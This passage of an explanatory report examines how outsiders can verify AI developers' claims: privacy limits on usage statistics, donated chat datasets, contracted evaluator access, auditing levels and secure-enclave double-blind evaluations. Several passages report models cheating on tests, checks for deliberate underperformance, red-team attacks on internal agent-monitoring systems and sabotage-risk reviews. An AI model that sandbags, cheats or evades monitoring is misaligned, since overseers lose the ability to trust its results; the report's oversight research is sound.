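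Tamkin and colleagues found both false positives and false negatives when they used Clio to examine Anthropic's own safety classifiers. The classifiers wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, some programming questions and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31% of a group of conversations involving "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. The researchers treated Claude's own ratings of harm as the correct answers. Those ratings had agreed well with human ones (a correlation of 0.84) on 200 conversations, but half of these came from chats the classifiers had already flagged. The other 100 were chosen at random, and that is too few to test anything that occurs once in 10,000 conversations.

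Reports on particular cases of misuse avoid some of these problems, because staff normally read the conversations before acting. With Clio's help, Anthropic found and banned a network of accounts generating search-engine spam, another producing explicit role-play, and several accounts reselling access to Claude. Outsiders can sometimes corroborate such a report, since spam and propaganda end up on public websites. But a list of cases does not show how common misuse is. If a company bans twice as many accounts as last year, misuse may have doubled, or its detection may have improved.

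### Why rare harms disappear from published figures

The rules that protect users' privacy in published statistics also hide rare harms. Chatterji and colleagues do not report figures for groups of fewer than 100 users. Suppose one ChatGPT message in 100,000 is a request for help with a particular crime. Their sample of 1.1 million messages would include about 11 such requests, from at most 11 people, so the crime would not appear in the results. Yet users were sending ChatGPT about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, of which about 26,000 would be requests for help with that crime.

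Dividing harms into finer categories hides more of them. If 110 people in the sample asked for help with some crime, a single category for all crimes would pass the threshold. If those people were split equally among five crimes, each category would have 22 people and none would be reported. A reader who sees no figure for a crime cannot tell whether nobody asked about it or 99 people did.

Clio has the same limitation. Tamkin and colleagues say that it is not useful for finding rare but serious events, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data* describes Clio's thresholds as requiring "a meaningful diversity of users", from which a reader cannot work out how common a harm must be to show up. Anthropic also does not disclose how many groups Clio sorts conversations into, because abusers could use the number to work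 out how much coordinated activity would escape notice. That is a good reason, but the secrecy also prevents outsiders from calculating what Clio would miss.

Readers can recover some suppressed figures by subtraction. Anthropic's appendix gives the example of a group of 100 conversations in which 70% of users show low frustration and 29% medium. The one remaining conversation must show high frustration, even if the report leaves that figure out. To prevent this, a developer has to suppress or merge other figures, which hides more information. Anthropic merges some groups that are too small to publish, so a published group may combine unrelated activities.

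OpenAI also adds random noise to the figures on Signals. According to an early 2026 version of OpenAI's methods page for the site, this provides differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can change a result. The noise barely changes the figures for common uses but can overwhelm those for rare ones. Suppose a developer counts up to 20 conversations per user and sets epsilon, the measure of privacy loss, at 1. The standard method would then change a published count by no more than 60 in either direction 95% of the time. Within that range, a count of 300,000 would change by at most 0.02%, but a true count of 11 could be published as anything from −49 to 71, so readers could not distinguish it from zero.

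When Anthropic's safety staff look for misuse, they use Clio without its minimum group sizes and privacy audit, and they can trace the results to individual accounts. The company may therefore know about rare harms that it cannot include in its public reports. It could publish more without exposing anyone, for example by writing "fewer than 100 users" where it now leaves a gap, or by giving a single total for all serious violations.

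### Monitoring conversations that the provider does not keep

Under zero data retention, even the provider's safety staff may have nothing to examine. A classifier can still check a message while the model is answering it and block the answer if necessary. But once the provider has deleted the text, it cannot read a sample of flagged messages to see how many were flagged correctly, or run an improved classifier on last month's conversations. It also cannot compare accounts over time. No individual conversation in the spam network broke Anthropic's rules, and Anthropic found the network only because Clio grouped similar requests from many accounts.

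Tamkin and colleagues report that Anthropic excluded trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements even from Clio's safety runs. Any misuse rate that Anthropic calculates with Clio therefore omits these customers. They may well misuse Claude less than the public does, but the rate cannot be used to check this. An attacker could also steal a trusted customer's password and misuse the account.

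Providers narrow this gap by limiting who can have zero data retention and by still keeping some records when it applies. Under their 2025 terms, for example, Anthropic kept the results of its safety filters and OpenAI kept some flagged images.

How useful these exceptions are for checking depends on what the provider keeps. If it keeps only the filter's results, then in the example above it would know there were 1,090 flags but could not find out that 1,000 were wrong. If it also keeps the flagged text, reviewers can measure how many flags are right, but not how many harmful conversations the filter missed. To measure that, they would also need some unflagged conversations, which the customer paid the provider not to keep.

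Encrypted processing can hide conversations from the provider even while the model processes them. The user's device encrypts the message, and only a secure enclave, the sealed part of a computer described earlier, can decrypt it. Any monitoring then has to happen inside the enclave, which might send out only a warning or a daily total. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing is also meant to allow monitoring without retention. Customers of any such system would want to know exactly what leaves the sealed environment and when. Members of the public reading the misuse figures would want to know how often the classifier inside it is wrong, which the provider could no longer check by reading real conversations.

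As a compromise, some customers could agree to let reviewers read a small random sample of their conversations. The results would apply to other customers only if those who agreed were typical, and people with something to hide would probably refuse.

### Independent collections of conversations

Researchers outside the companies have gathered their own collections of conversations, either by offering people a free chatbot or by asking them to donate their chat histories. These collections are much smaller than the companies' data, but people can read the conversations and check how a program has classified them.

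*WildChat* (2024) describes the best-known collection, which has grown from one million conversations to 4.8 million. Its creators gave people free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for permission to publish their chats. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) notes that users needed no account, which may have attracted people who wanted to test the model's limits with explicit or prohibited requests. *Trust No Bot* (2024) raises the same concern. The larger version also contains a lot of automated traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in daily activity late in the collection period and analyzes only conversations from before September 2024.

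Researchers collect donated histories by asking people to download their ChatGPT records and hand them over. In the largest such study here, *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan for their complete histories. The participants came from Clickworker, a site where people do small online jobs. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) uses histories from 300 people who had used their right under European law to obtain their data. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) draws on a panel from Prolific, a site that recruits people for research.

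| Collection | Size | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| *WildChat* | 1 million conversations at first, later 4.8 million | Heavy users, people avoiding accounts, automated traffic |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people | Online workers and students; two thirds are men |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | Histories from 300 people | People willing to request and donate their data |
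| *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* | 767 donors in the first round, 425 histories in the second | Experienced survey participants who use ChatGPT every week |

Most people decline to donate. In the Prolific study, only 767 of 2,884 participants (27%) completed the first round and gave their history. Donors may also differ from non-donors. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of Character.AI users, found that the most intensive users were less likely to donate their chats, as were people with higher well-being. The researchers adjusted their results statistically, but an adjustment can account only for differences they measured or modelled.

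Roy Chowdhury and Garimella provide the most direct check on a company's figures, because they applied OpenAI's published topic categories and instructions to conversations that OpenAI had not selected. Practical guidance made up 28.8% of their conversations, compared with about 29% of messages in OpenAI's study. Work made up about 21%, compared with OpenAI's 27%, but that comparison is looser because they used Anthropic's instructions to identify work, and their group included many students and few office workers. The match on practical guidance suggests that OpenAI's sample was not badly distorted. It is only weak evidence that the topic classifier was right, since both studies used the same topic instructions and an OpenAI model, and would tend to repeat the same mistakes.

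When Roy Chowdhury and Garimella used a program to group the conversations without fixed categories, they found uses that OpenAI's list had obscured. Health was the largest group in India and Brazil, and translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan. OpenAI's category of practical guidance does not separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice.

Their study also shows how much a result can depend on the analysis. In an earlier draft, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella reported that the share of conversations in which people asked ChatGPT to carry out tasks rose from under 20% in early 2023 to 30–35% by late 2025. In the September 2026 version, they report that this share did not grow. Both versions use the same 202,590 conversations, so the difference comes from the analysis. A company could change its analysis in the same way before publishing without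 anyone outside knowing.

Estimates from WildChat vary just as much. Willison reports in *What do people really ask chatbots* that the Washington Post classed 7% of a random sample of 458 queries as coding. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat and a similar public collection and put coding at 15–25% of conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella estimate in their earlier draft that WildChat overstates programming by four to seven times compared with their donated histories. Anyone using WildChat to check a company's figures should therefore apply the company's own definitions, and even then should expect WildChat's users to differ from the company's.

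These collections are a much weaker check on claims about misuse. If 0.01% of conversations are harmful, 202,590 typical conversations would include only about 20 harmful ones, and people who have used ChatGPT to plan a crime are unlikely to donate their history to a university. WildChat probably overrepresents misuse, because it offered free access without an account. Neither collection can be used to confirm or refute a company's claim that one conversation in 10,000 is harmful.

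## Giving outside evaluators access under contract

A developer that will not publish its records can still show some of them to an outside evaluator who signs a contract. The developer decides what the evaluator may see, and the contract limits what the evaluator may say about it. Much of the published evidence on these arrangements comes from METR, one of the three groups in Anthropic's 2026 pilot. METR has worked on pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 11 model evaluations from 2025 and 2026. Eight were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download, so METR could test them without the developers' help.

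### Five kinds of access

Each kind of access lets the evaluator check different things and puts different secrets at risk:

| Access | What the evaluator can check | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the model responds to particular prompts | The test questions, to the developer |
| Interface with logging turned off | The same | The test questions, if the developer breaks its promise or makes a mistake |
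| The model's reasoning or weights, or versions without safeguards | Whether the model underperforms on purpose, and what it could do if its safeguards failed | Trade secrets, and with the weights the product itself |
| Work on the developer's premises or internal systems | Whether internal safeguards withstand an attack | Weaknesses in those safeguards |
| Internal documents and incident records | Whether the evidence supports the developer's conclusions | Business plans, security details, and information about staff and users |

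Most evaluators use the same interface as customers. They can prove that a model will do something dangerous by getting it to do so, but they can't rule it out by failing, because a better prompt might have worked. They also can't be sure which version of the model they tested. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to a weaker version of a model when demand is high, or update it partway through an evaluation, without telling the evaluator. Some evaluators get access before a model's release, but rarely more than a few weeks ahead.

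Turning off logging protects the questions but doesn't help the evaluator learn more. Evaluation contracts are usually confidential, so outsiders seldom know which evaluators have this protection. According to Brundage and colleagues, developers often decline to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data.

Deeper access makes new checks possible. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text can reveal that a model is deliberately doing badly on a test. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of the model cheating.

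METR and Apollo Research, which mainly tests models for deception, have had this kind of access. So have two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues list everything they knew such evaluators had received by January 2026: testing through an interface, a few internal documents, the models' reasoning, versions of the models trained to comply with any request, private assurances from the companies, and one staff interview.

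In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) write that they know of no outside evaluator who has received a copy of a leading model's weights so that test questions stay secret. They add that many evaluators do get direct access to weights for other high-stakes tests, but that these tend to be people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. As a result, the evaluators who run the deepest tests are often the least independent of the developer.

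Outsiders have also tested systems that exist only inside a company. METR's *Updates* describes two such projects from 2026. In the first, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In the second, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. Both projects uncovered new vulnerabilities, which nobody could have found through the public interface.

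Evaluators with access to internal documents can check a company's reasoning. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its models, criticising the evidence Anthropic sets out in them. When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, OpenAI told it privately how capable it expected its future models to be, and METR included this in its analysis. METR has also briefly investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. But a company usually chooses which documents to hand over, so an evaluator who finds its argument sound may still not know what the company left out.

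### Keeping test questions secret

Evaluators keep their test questions from developers so that the questions don't leak into a model's training data, a problem called contamination. Trask and colleagues cite two studies of it. Xu and colleagues (2024) found strong evidence of contamination in about half of the 31 models they examined. Schaeffer and colleagues (2026) found that contamination inflates scores, and that the inflation grows with the amount of contamination and the size of the model.

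Xu and colleagues studied public benchmarks, whose questions can reach a training set from the web. Their result shows that developers often fail to keep test questions out of their training data, even when they could look up which ones to exclude. It is not evidence that developers train on questions that evaluators send them privately.

In a safety test, contamination makes a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model complies with 100 of an evaluator's 1,000 harmful requests, a failure rate of 10%. The developer then trains the next version to refuse 500 of those requests, chosen at random, and the training has no effect on any others. The new version will comply with only about 50 of the 1,000, so its failure rate will appear to have halved. But it would still comply with about 100 of 1,000 new requests of the same kind.

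Secret questions do not prevent every kind of gaming. Trask and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Singh and colleagues, which reported that one leading developer tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and published the top scorer. If all 27 had been equally good, luck alone would have put the top score about two standard deviations above their average. A contract could prevent this by requiring the developer to disclose how many versions it had tested.

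#### Checking a no-logging promise

A developer's promise not to log test questions is a claim about user data, so the evaluator is in much the same position as the hospital with its patient notes. The evaluator can't search the developer's servers, and an engineer tracing a fault might save a copy of the questions without meaning to break the promise. Trask and colleagues warn that neither contracts nor systems without logs can rule out accidental leaks into later training.

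Even under zero data retention, some providers keep material that their safety filters flag, and those filters should flag a safety evaluator's question about making a nerve agent. An evaluator who accepts the provider's standard terms could therefore lose control of the most sensitive questions first. In fields such as biosecurity, leaked questions and model answers could help someone make a weapon, as well as spoil the test.

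Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on evaluation data without the evaluator's consent. They also suggest that evaluators add canaries to their questions. But the experiments on training data showed that testers may be unable to detect a text the model was trained on only once, because the model may retain too little of it.

An evaluator with enough questions can run a simpler test. They divide the questions at random before the first evaluation, send the developer one half and keep the other. They then run both halves on the developer's next model. If the developer has not trained on the questions, the model should score about the same on both. With 500 questions in each half and a score of around 60%, chance would produce a gap of more than six percentage points only about once in 20 tests. A larger gap in favour of the half sent earlier would suggest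 a leak. The test would miss a small leak, and the evaluator can't repeat it with the same questions because the developer has received both halves.

In a double-blind evaluation, the test runs in sealed hardware that hides the questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator.

### What the public is allowed to learn

Evaluators protect developers' secrets partly by limiting what their own staff can say. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. Only researchers working on an evaluation can see the unreleased model's output, and they refer to the model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". METR's staff may rely only on public information when they comment on a developer. For example, they can say that a company's published safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but they should avoid saying that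 no company is close to a particular capability. These rules are sensible, but they prevent some of the best-informed outsiders from freely correcting misleading claims.

Developers also have to trust the evaluator's security. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

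The contracts are mostly secret, though OpenAI has published extracts from its pre-release testing agreements. Companies and evaluators negotiate each contract separately. Brundage and colleagues note that Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments without naming who carried them out. The AI Evaluator Forum, which METR and other evaluators founded in December 2025, has proposed a standard called AEF-1 that covers disclosure of who did the evaluation, its scope, and any limits on access and publication.

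#### Saying that a developer refused access

If an evaluator cannot disclose that a developer refused a request, readers may assume that the evaluator saw everything it needed. Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to list what the auditors did not examine and why, including any refusal of access. If the developer had no good reason to refuse, the auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditing standards provide.

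Reporting that a developer refused access conflicts with good practice on secrecy. METR warns its staff that confirming they do *not* have access to something can also give information away. An evaluator that never confirms a lack of access can't tell the public that a developer refused its request to see a model. The contract should therefore include an explicit right to report refusals. The evaluator has to secure that right before the work begins, when the developer can still choose someone else.

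#### Review and redaction before publication

Many contracts let the developer read a report before publication. This review can catch accidental leaks and mistakes, but it also gives the developer a chance to soften criticism. METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 includes a "Note on independence" about the review it went through. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, later listed what METR had removed: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. He said that the cuts did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, and he considered the review reasonable for a report that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

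The cuts to the checklist matter most. The checklist consisted of questions for OpenAI, and METR said the answers made it more confident that the test results were not misleading. That confidence depended partly on OpenAI's word, and readers could not see all the details they needed to judge how reliable the answers were.

An evaluator who has seen the full text can at least tell readers whether the redactions are reasonable. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers, and assessed both the argument and the proposed redactions in its March 2026 review. Readers then have to trust METR about the missing passages, which is better than trusting Anthropic.

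Two months later, METR (2026) was much more critical of another report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used the model, and METR thought it showed little because of the sample size and how the questions were framed.

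METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covers only one section of Anthropic's report, and METR discloses that it used non-public material, some of it from an earlier review. Readers therefore know that they cannot check all of METR's evidence themselves.

### The proposal for frontier AI auditing

*Frontier AI Auditing* is the most detailed plan for making such access routine. Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to verify leading developers' claims about safety and security, and to judge the developers' practices against laws, industry standards and their own policies. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

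Information security includes protecting customers' data from theft, so an audit of this kind could answer some of the hospital's questions. Evaluators with confidential access have mostly tested for other dangers, such as whether a model helps with weapons or hacking, so a provider can't answer a question about patient notes by citing one of those evaluations.

The auditors would examine the whole company, because an accurate test of one model can still mislead. A company might pass an audit of its main chatbot while running a riskier version internally, or loosen a filter soon after the auditors leave. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the conditions each conclusion depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and want the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change.

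They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), with very uncertain estimates of the cost:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; interface access to several versions, and some internal information | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, and staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
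| AAL-3, high | Several years; weights, training data, and any process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, unannounced inspections, and hardware checks | Entirely new ways of evading detection | Several million dollars a year |

A typical AAL-1 conclusion would be that the auditors tested a system for three weeks and found no evidence that it could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they might say that they repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that the company followed its rules for releasing the model. They would also check that the model they tested is the one customers are using. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

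To protect a company's secrets, auditors could work on its premises or on monitored devices that it supplies. Each auditor might see only part of the material and could be legally liable for leaking it. The company's board would get the full report, while the public would get a summary and the auditors' statement that the summary is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over redactions. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to withhold some details, but say these reasons explain only part of what is missing from public reports today.

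The paper counts METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. But METR explained in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight. The two differ partly in terminology, since AAL-1 is a low standard that lets auditors largely accept what the company tells them. Some of the paper's authors also work for METR or Apollo Research, obvious candidates to carry out such audits, so they are not neutral about the proposal.

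### Who pays the auditors

Auditors who depend on a company for income have a reason to please it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from advising it before the energy company collapsed in scandal. Brundage and colleagues would separate auditing from consulting, bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, and make people wait before moving between jobs at the auditor and the company. A non-profit body with government-approved standards would inspect the auditors' work.

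The paper also recommends limiting how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%, which would be hard to meet with so few leading developers. An auditor that earned equal fees from six of them, with no other income, would get almost 17% from each. Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead, but there is little evidence on how well these alternatives work, and the paper does not choose between them. However, it requires that someone other than the audited company pay at AAL-3.

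METR avoids the problem by taking no payment for its assessments. It relies mainly on donations and has not accepted funding from AI companies, although it uses significant free access to their models. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still depends on developers, which can refuse access next time.

So far, METR does not seem to have lost access to Anthropic for criticizing it. After its critical review in May 2026, METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before release and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report. This is encouraging, but it concerns one developer, and outsiders can't see whether METR has softened other findings or whether other evaluators have lost access.

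Finding staff may be harder than finding money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on testing the most advanced models for safety. The UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff, but METR has roughly 21–50 employees and Apollo Research 15–20. When audits are voluntary, careless companies can avoid them, so the burden falls on the more careful ones. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require audits before buying AI for uses such as health and defence, and that auditors automate more of their work.

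Even well-funded, independent auditors may miss a company's lies. Financial audits have a poor record of catching deliberate fraud, although much of the public believes they guarantee there is none. Brundage and colleagues hope to avoid this misunderstanding by having auditors state the assurance level in every report. That would help people who read the reports, but a provider could still advertise its product as "independently audited" after a three-week test that relied heavily on its own statements.

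## Running a check inside sealed hardware

A double-blind evaluation runs in a secure enclave, which should protect both the evaluator's questions and the developer's weights. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that good testing needs privacy for both sides, and that existing arrangements neglect the evaluator's privacy. The same hardware can keep a hospital's patient notes hidden from the AI provider whose model summarises them.

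### How an enclave works

Whoever operates an ordinary computer can read everything in its memory. The operator can also run a different program from the one the customer asked for and send back false results. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask et al.) explains how an enclave should prevent both. Suppose the hospital wants a provider's model, running on a machine rented from a cloud company, to summarise its notes without either company reading them.

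At the factory, the manufacturer burns unique secret numbers into each processor. The processor derives a private key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the processor signs a message with its private key, anyone can use the certificate to check that the signature came from a genuine processor.

When an enclave starts, the chip creates a separate, temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory. The chip destroys this key when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it writes to disk. An administrator who controls the rest of the machine can therefore see that the enclave is using memory but cannot read the notes.

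The chip also records which software the enclave is running. As the first layer of software loads, the chip computes its fingerprint, called a measurement, using a hash function like those in commitments to training data. That layer then measures the next one before handing over control, and so on through the operating system to the program that runs the model.

On request, the chip signs the measurements and sends them in a report, a process called remote attestation. The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated when it started, and the hospital encrypts its notes with that key. Without this step, the provider could show the hospital a genuine report from one machine and receive the notes on another.

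A measurement is a long number, and the hospital needs to know which software it stands for. To establish this, someone has to build the program from its published source code and get the same number. Builds of the same code often differ slightly, for instance because they include the date, so the developer has to remove such differences to make the build reproducible. The hospital can leave the rebuilding to an auditor. It can also rely on anyone else who rebuilds the program, since a single honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch would expose software that had been substituted for the published version.

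Before sending any notes, the hospital's software checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that every measurement matches its expected value. It also checks that the report includes a random number the software has just sent, which shows that the provider is not replaying an old report. If any check fails, the notes stay at the hospital.

These checks show which program is running, but not whether it protects the notes. If the program emailed every summary to the provider, the report would still be valid. Somebody has to read the code and confirm that it gives the data no way to leave, which usually means removing remote login and restricting outgoing messages. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) gives the example of a person who runs an AI assistant in an enclave and verifies it correctly. The assistant sends its prompts to Claude,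 which runs outside the enclave, so Anthropic receives the data even though the hardware has not failed.

Attestation is also little help in judging the quality of a result. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* proposes giving each grant application a signed record that links the original file, the model, the scoring rules and the score. An applicant could use the record to show that the agency had scored an altered file or used the wrong rules, but not that the score was unfair.

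### Who still has to be trusted

Trask and colleagues describe the remaining risk as collusion, because a cloud company that wanted to read the notes would need help from the hardware manufacturer. In practice the hospital relies on several parties, including the manufacturer, which must have designed the chip correctly and kept its certification keys safe. Gloria Z considers this the hardest part of the arrangement to accept, since anyone who can certify a key can produce valid reports for any software without owning a chip.

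The lowest layers of software, which control the processor, are closed-source, so outsiders cannot rebuild them. Trask and colleagues point out that the possible damage is limited because a user can reject any version older than a chosen one, and because the manufacturer supplies the same software to everyone, so a cloud company cannot use it to target one customer. That helps against a dishonest cloud company, but not against a manufacturer that has put a back door in every chip.

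Large AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), which have their own memory, keys and attestation reports. The hospital therefore has to trust the GPU's manufacturer, usually Nvidia, as well as Intel or AMD, which makes the main processor. The two chips also have to encrypt the traffic between them.

An enclave cannot check whether it has received the right data. Attestation could show that an agreed search of the provider's storage ran to completion, but the provider would still choose which files to load.

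### The double-blind evaluation of Gemini

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) reports that two outside evaluators tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models, in an enclave. The evaluators were AVERI, a non-profit institute that works on AI auditing, and Singapore's AI safety institute. The non-profit OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that coordinated the test.

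AVERI used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve that no model had ever processed, and covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. Singapore's institute used its own secret prompts, which tried to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular. The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* has seven steps:

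1. The developer gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and test code.
2. One of them starts the enclave and pays for it. The only extra power this confers is the ability to switch it off.
3. Each party requests a signed report and checks the enclave's software.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can upload a mock model or mock test for the other to practise on.
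5. Each uploads its real material over an encrypted connection, blacking out any parts of its code that are trade secrets.
6. Each reviews the other's code and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to the party or parties they agreed on.

In step 6, the parties must approve code even though parts of it are blacked out. PySyft makes this reasonable by limiting what those parts can do. Even a secret model consists of elementary operations, such as adding two tables of numbers, that are found in public software libraries. The parties agree on a list of operations that cannot send data anywhere, and a program confirms that the hidden code uses nothing else. The evaluator then knows that the hidden code cannot leak the prompts, without learning how the model works.

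For the AILuminate test, Google's cloud provided a machine with an Intel processor and a single Nvidia H100 GPU. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the responses and had its own staff judge them. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. *Double Blind Evals* does not report how Gemini scored, so the pilot provides evidence about the method but not the model's safety.

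Trask and colleagues state that the enclave adds less than 5% to the computing needed. They take this figure from a 2023 article by Nvidia, which makes the GPU, and report no measurement of their own. If the figure is roughly right, the extra computing is not an obstacle. They found the legal agreements and code review much more burdensome than the computing.

#### The gaps in the pilot

Trask and colleagues disclose three ways in which the pilot fell short of the procedure. First, step 6 would have required Google to rewrite the software that runs Gemini so that it used only public operations, which the team judged too large a job. As a result, some of Google's code went into the enclave even though nobody outside Google could inspect it or confirm that it used only approved operations. AVERI knew about this limitation and accepted it.

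Outsiders also could not reproduce the enclave's operating system. Google publishes the system's source code and expected measurements, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody without the keys can produce an identical copy. AVERI could confirm that the enclave was running the version Google had published, but it could not independently confirm that this version was built from the published source.

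Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report. Google also owned the model and the data centre, so AVERI was relying on the company whose access it was trying to prevent. Isaac and colleagues do not mention these gaps in their announcement, and they claim more than the pilot established when they say the method can "cryptographically verify" that the prompts stay private.

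Even so, the arrangement protects well against accidental leaks, because the prompts never reached Google's ordinary servers. Such leaks are probably the more common threat to test questions. The arrangement protects much less against deliberate copying by Google, because Google controlled the uninspected code and the verification service.

#### The 2024 pilot

An earlier test had a more independent set-up but used no confidential material. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes this test, which OpenMined carried out in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute. GPT-2, an old model with public weights, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset, CAMEL-bio, stood in for the institute's confidential questions.

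The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia verified the attestation. Neither company owned the model or the questions, so the party with a reason to cheat was not checking its own machine. A future evaluation could combine this arrangement with real secrets like those in the 2026 pilot, if a developer would send its weights to an enclave in another company's data centre.

Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent most of the time agreeing to the computation, even though the model was public and the test was tiny. Participants asked for something as simple as the lock icon that browsers show for a secure website.

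Neither pilot shows that the method works for the largest models, which do not fit on one GPU. These models need a cluster of enclaves that pass data to each other, and the 2024 report warns that the timing of this traffic could reveal proprietary details about the model. Trask and colleagues plan to try clusters next.

### Tying a test result to the model in use

A customer who reads the results of a double-blind evaluation still can't tell whether the tested model is the one answering their questions. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a way to connect the two. Their method has three stages, each in a fresh enclave:

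1. If the model is too large for the enclave, the developer compresses it there. The enclave publishes a signed statement linking the fingerprints of the original and the compressed version.
2. The auditor loads its test and the developer loads the model. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement linking the fingerprints of both to the score.
3. When a customer sends a prompt, another enclave checks that the model it has loaded matches the published fingerprint, and refuses to continue if it does not. The customer receives the answer with a signed statement linking it to the prompt, the model and the audit score.

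If the answer turned out to be harmful, the customer could show the statement to a regulator as proof of which model had produced it. The method would also catch honest mistakes, such as a developer releasing the wrong version.

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype using enclaves on Amazon's cloud. They tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, with 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Amazon's enclaves could not use GPUs, so the team ran the model on ordinary processors and compared it with the uncompressed model on a GPU without an enclave:

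| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Correct answers to knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity of summaries to human ones (BERT score) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The enclave itself slowed the model by only about 10%. Using it cost 2.2 times as much as running without one, mainly because the team had to rent a larger machine. The lack of a GPU made a far bigger difference. A million-token audit would take over six days in this enclave, compared with less than an hour and a half on the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report that the enclave cost 21.7 times as much as the GPU, but their own prices give a ratio of about 48, and 21.7 is the ratio for the ordinary processor without an enclave. They expect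 a version that uses GPUs with enclave support to cost perhaps five times as much as normal.

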